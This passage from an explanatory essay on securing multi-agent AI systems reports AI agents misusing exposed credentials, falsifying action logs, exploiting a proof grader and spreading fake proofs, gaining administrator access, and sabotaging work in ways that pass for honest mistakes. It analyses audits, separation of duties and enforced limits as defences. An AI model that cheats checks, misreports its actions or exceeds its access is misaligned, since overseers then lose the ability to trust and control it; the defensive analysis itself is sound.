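One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. Binding the credentials to a private key would have made the copies useless, but OpenAI could not have added this protection alone, because the service that accepts a credential has to check the key.

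Time limits probably helped. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though partly because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

None of these measures would have stopped an agent from trying to cheat on its own task. In the investigators' data, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying records of their actions, and roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained some false entries, all on a small scale. An enforcement point therefore needs to keep its own record somewhere the agents can't write to.

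### How cheating spreads

Agents that had already started to cheat might join others easily, but cheating can also spread to a group that began honestly. How far it spreads depends on how many agents see each other's work. Suppose each agent sees the work of d others, and 40% of those who see a cheat copy it. An agent that copied the cheat from one neighbour will then pass it on to about 0.4 × (d − 1) others. That is 0.8 with three neighbours each, so the spread dies out, but 1.2 with four, so it grows. If 100 agents all read the same library, each sees the work of 99 others, and a cheat can spread even if only 2% of those who see it copy it (0.02 × 98 ≈ 2).

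A cheat spread through a shared library used by agents at Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs and saved it in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. tbreak reports that the group had solved 37 problems honestly before it fraudulently passed the remaining 34 in 27 minutes.

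About 24% of those agents resisted. They checked the fake proofs, warned others, refused to take part or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A designer could let each agent put a suspicious result on hold until a person reviews it. A misaligned agent might use this to delay honest work, so the system would have to limit how many results each agent could hold.

### Bad work within the rules

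The cheating provers needed no extra permissions, since they were supposed to submit proofs and read the library. Lampson had already distinguished this kind of harm from leaks. A service that performs badly stays within its authority, and Lampson saw no general technical remedy "short of program certification", which would mean showing in advance that the program does what it should. Nobody can yet do this for a language model that runs a company's accounts.

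Lampson found it reassuring that bad work leaves evidence. A customer who gets a wrong answer can show it to the supplier and demand compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. The evidence helps most when the right answer is easy to recognise, but an agent's deliberate bad work could pass for an ordinary mistake. For example, an agent that reviews software might approve a change it has identified as faulty, a research agent might give up early on an experiment and report that the idea failed, and a paying agent might hold back the printer's payment until a discount for early payment expires.

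Audits catch such behaviour only if it happens often enough. Suppose an agent deliberately spoils a share f of its tasks, and an auditor who examines a spoiled task recognises the problem with probability d. The chance of catching at least one in n randomly chosen tasks is

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ.

If the agent spoils 2% of its tasks and the auditor recognises half of the spoiled tasks examined, 100 audits have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the agent spoils a single task in 10,000, the chance is about 0.5%. That single task could be the one that matters most, so the company needs a check before any action that could do serious damage.

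### Separating duties

Accountants have long divided transactions so that no one person controls every step. At the invoice company, one agent could add suppliers, another could propose payments, and a third could approve them. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include a similar rule, separation of privilege, which they illustrate with a lock that needs two keys.

Let p be the chance that the first agent proposes a harmful payment, and q the chance that the second approves it once proposed. The payment goes through with probability p × q. If both are 1%, that is 1 in 10,000. But two copies of the same model may fail in the same cases, so q could be much higher. If q is 90%, the second agent blocks only one in ten harmful proposals, and the chance of a harmful payment rises to about 1 in 111.

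The approving agent, like a judge that reviews payments, should work from the company's own records and preferably run on a different model. Ordinary software could approve simple payments, since it can't be talked into joining a scheme. Separating duties also requires confining the two agents so that they can't exchange messages outside the approval process.

An orchestrator with authority both to propose and to approve payments can make itself look like two parties by creating a sub-agent for each task and instructing both. The payment service would then receive requests from two agents with separate keys. If tokens include the full delegation chain, as Niyikiza's do, the service could require that the two chains share no agents and meet only at the company's own server. This would stop the orchestrator from supplying both the proposal and the approval, though two independent agents could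 still collude.

Separation means more work has to wait for someone else, so it makes most sense for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as adding a payee or changing bank details.

### Bounds that don't depend on motives

Shapiro asked what it would be worth to run an email program containing a hostile stranger's code and "never have to worry" about what it did to the rest of the system. If the invoice company's payment service enforces the €30,000 ceiling, the company can lose at most €30,000 through that service, whether an agent is hijacked, misaligned or mistaken. This limit is useful because motives are hard to establish. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand transcripts of the July agents' reasoning and still described their answers as preliminary.

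The opposing view is that very capable agents will find flaws in the enforcement itself. Near the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents gained administrator access to the shared software service. The investigators also think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. A large group of agents can try many attacks that designers did not think to test for.

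Suppose each attempt to find a flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and 700 agents make 100 attempts each. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50%.

If the agents are isolated and each can use only flaws it finds itself, on average 0.7 of them get past the limits. If they share what they find, there is a 50% chance that all 700 do, so the average is about 350. Isolation greatly reduces how many agents can use a flaw, though it doesn't make the flaw harder to find.

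The disagreement depends partly on how much software has to be free of flaws. The seL4 proof covers 8,830 lines of code, but a company's agents also depend on gateways, package services, identity servers and other firms' systems, most of which nobody has verified. Proofs may come to require much less work, judging by how fast Anthropic's agents worked on Fermat's Last Theorem. But a proof covers only the channels in its model, and Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system.

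People who expect enforcement to fail eventually still have reason to keep it, because it stops less capable agents and makes others spend time on attempts that a monitor might notice. But they also have reason not to give agents any authority that would ruin the company if misused, such as unrestricted control of its bank account, however strong the checks are.
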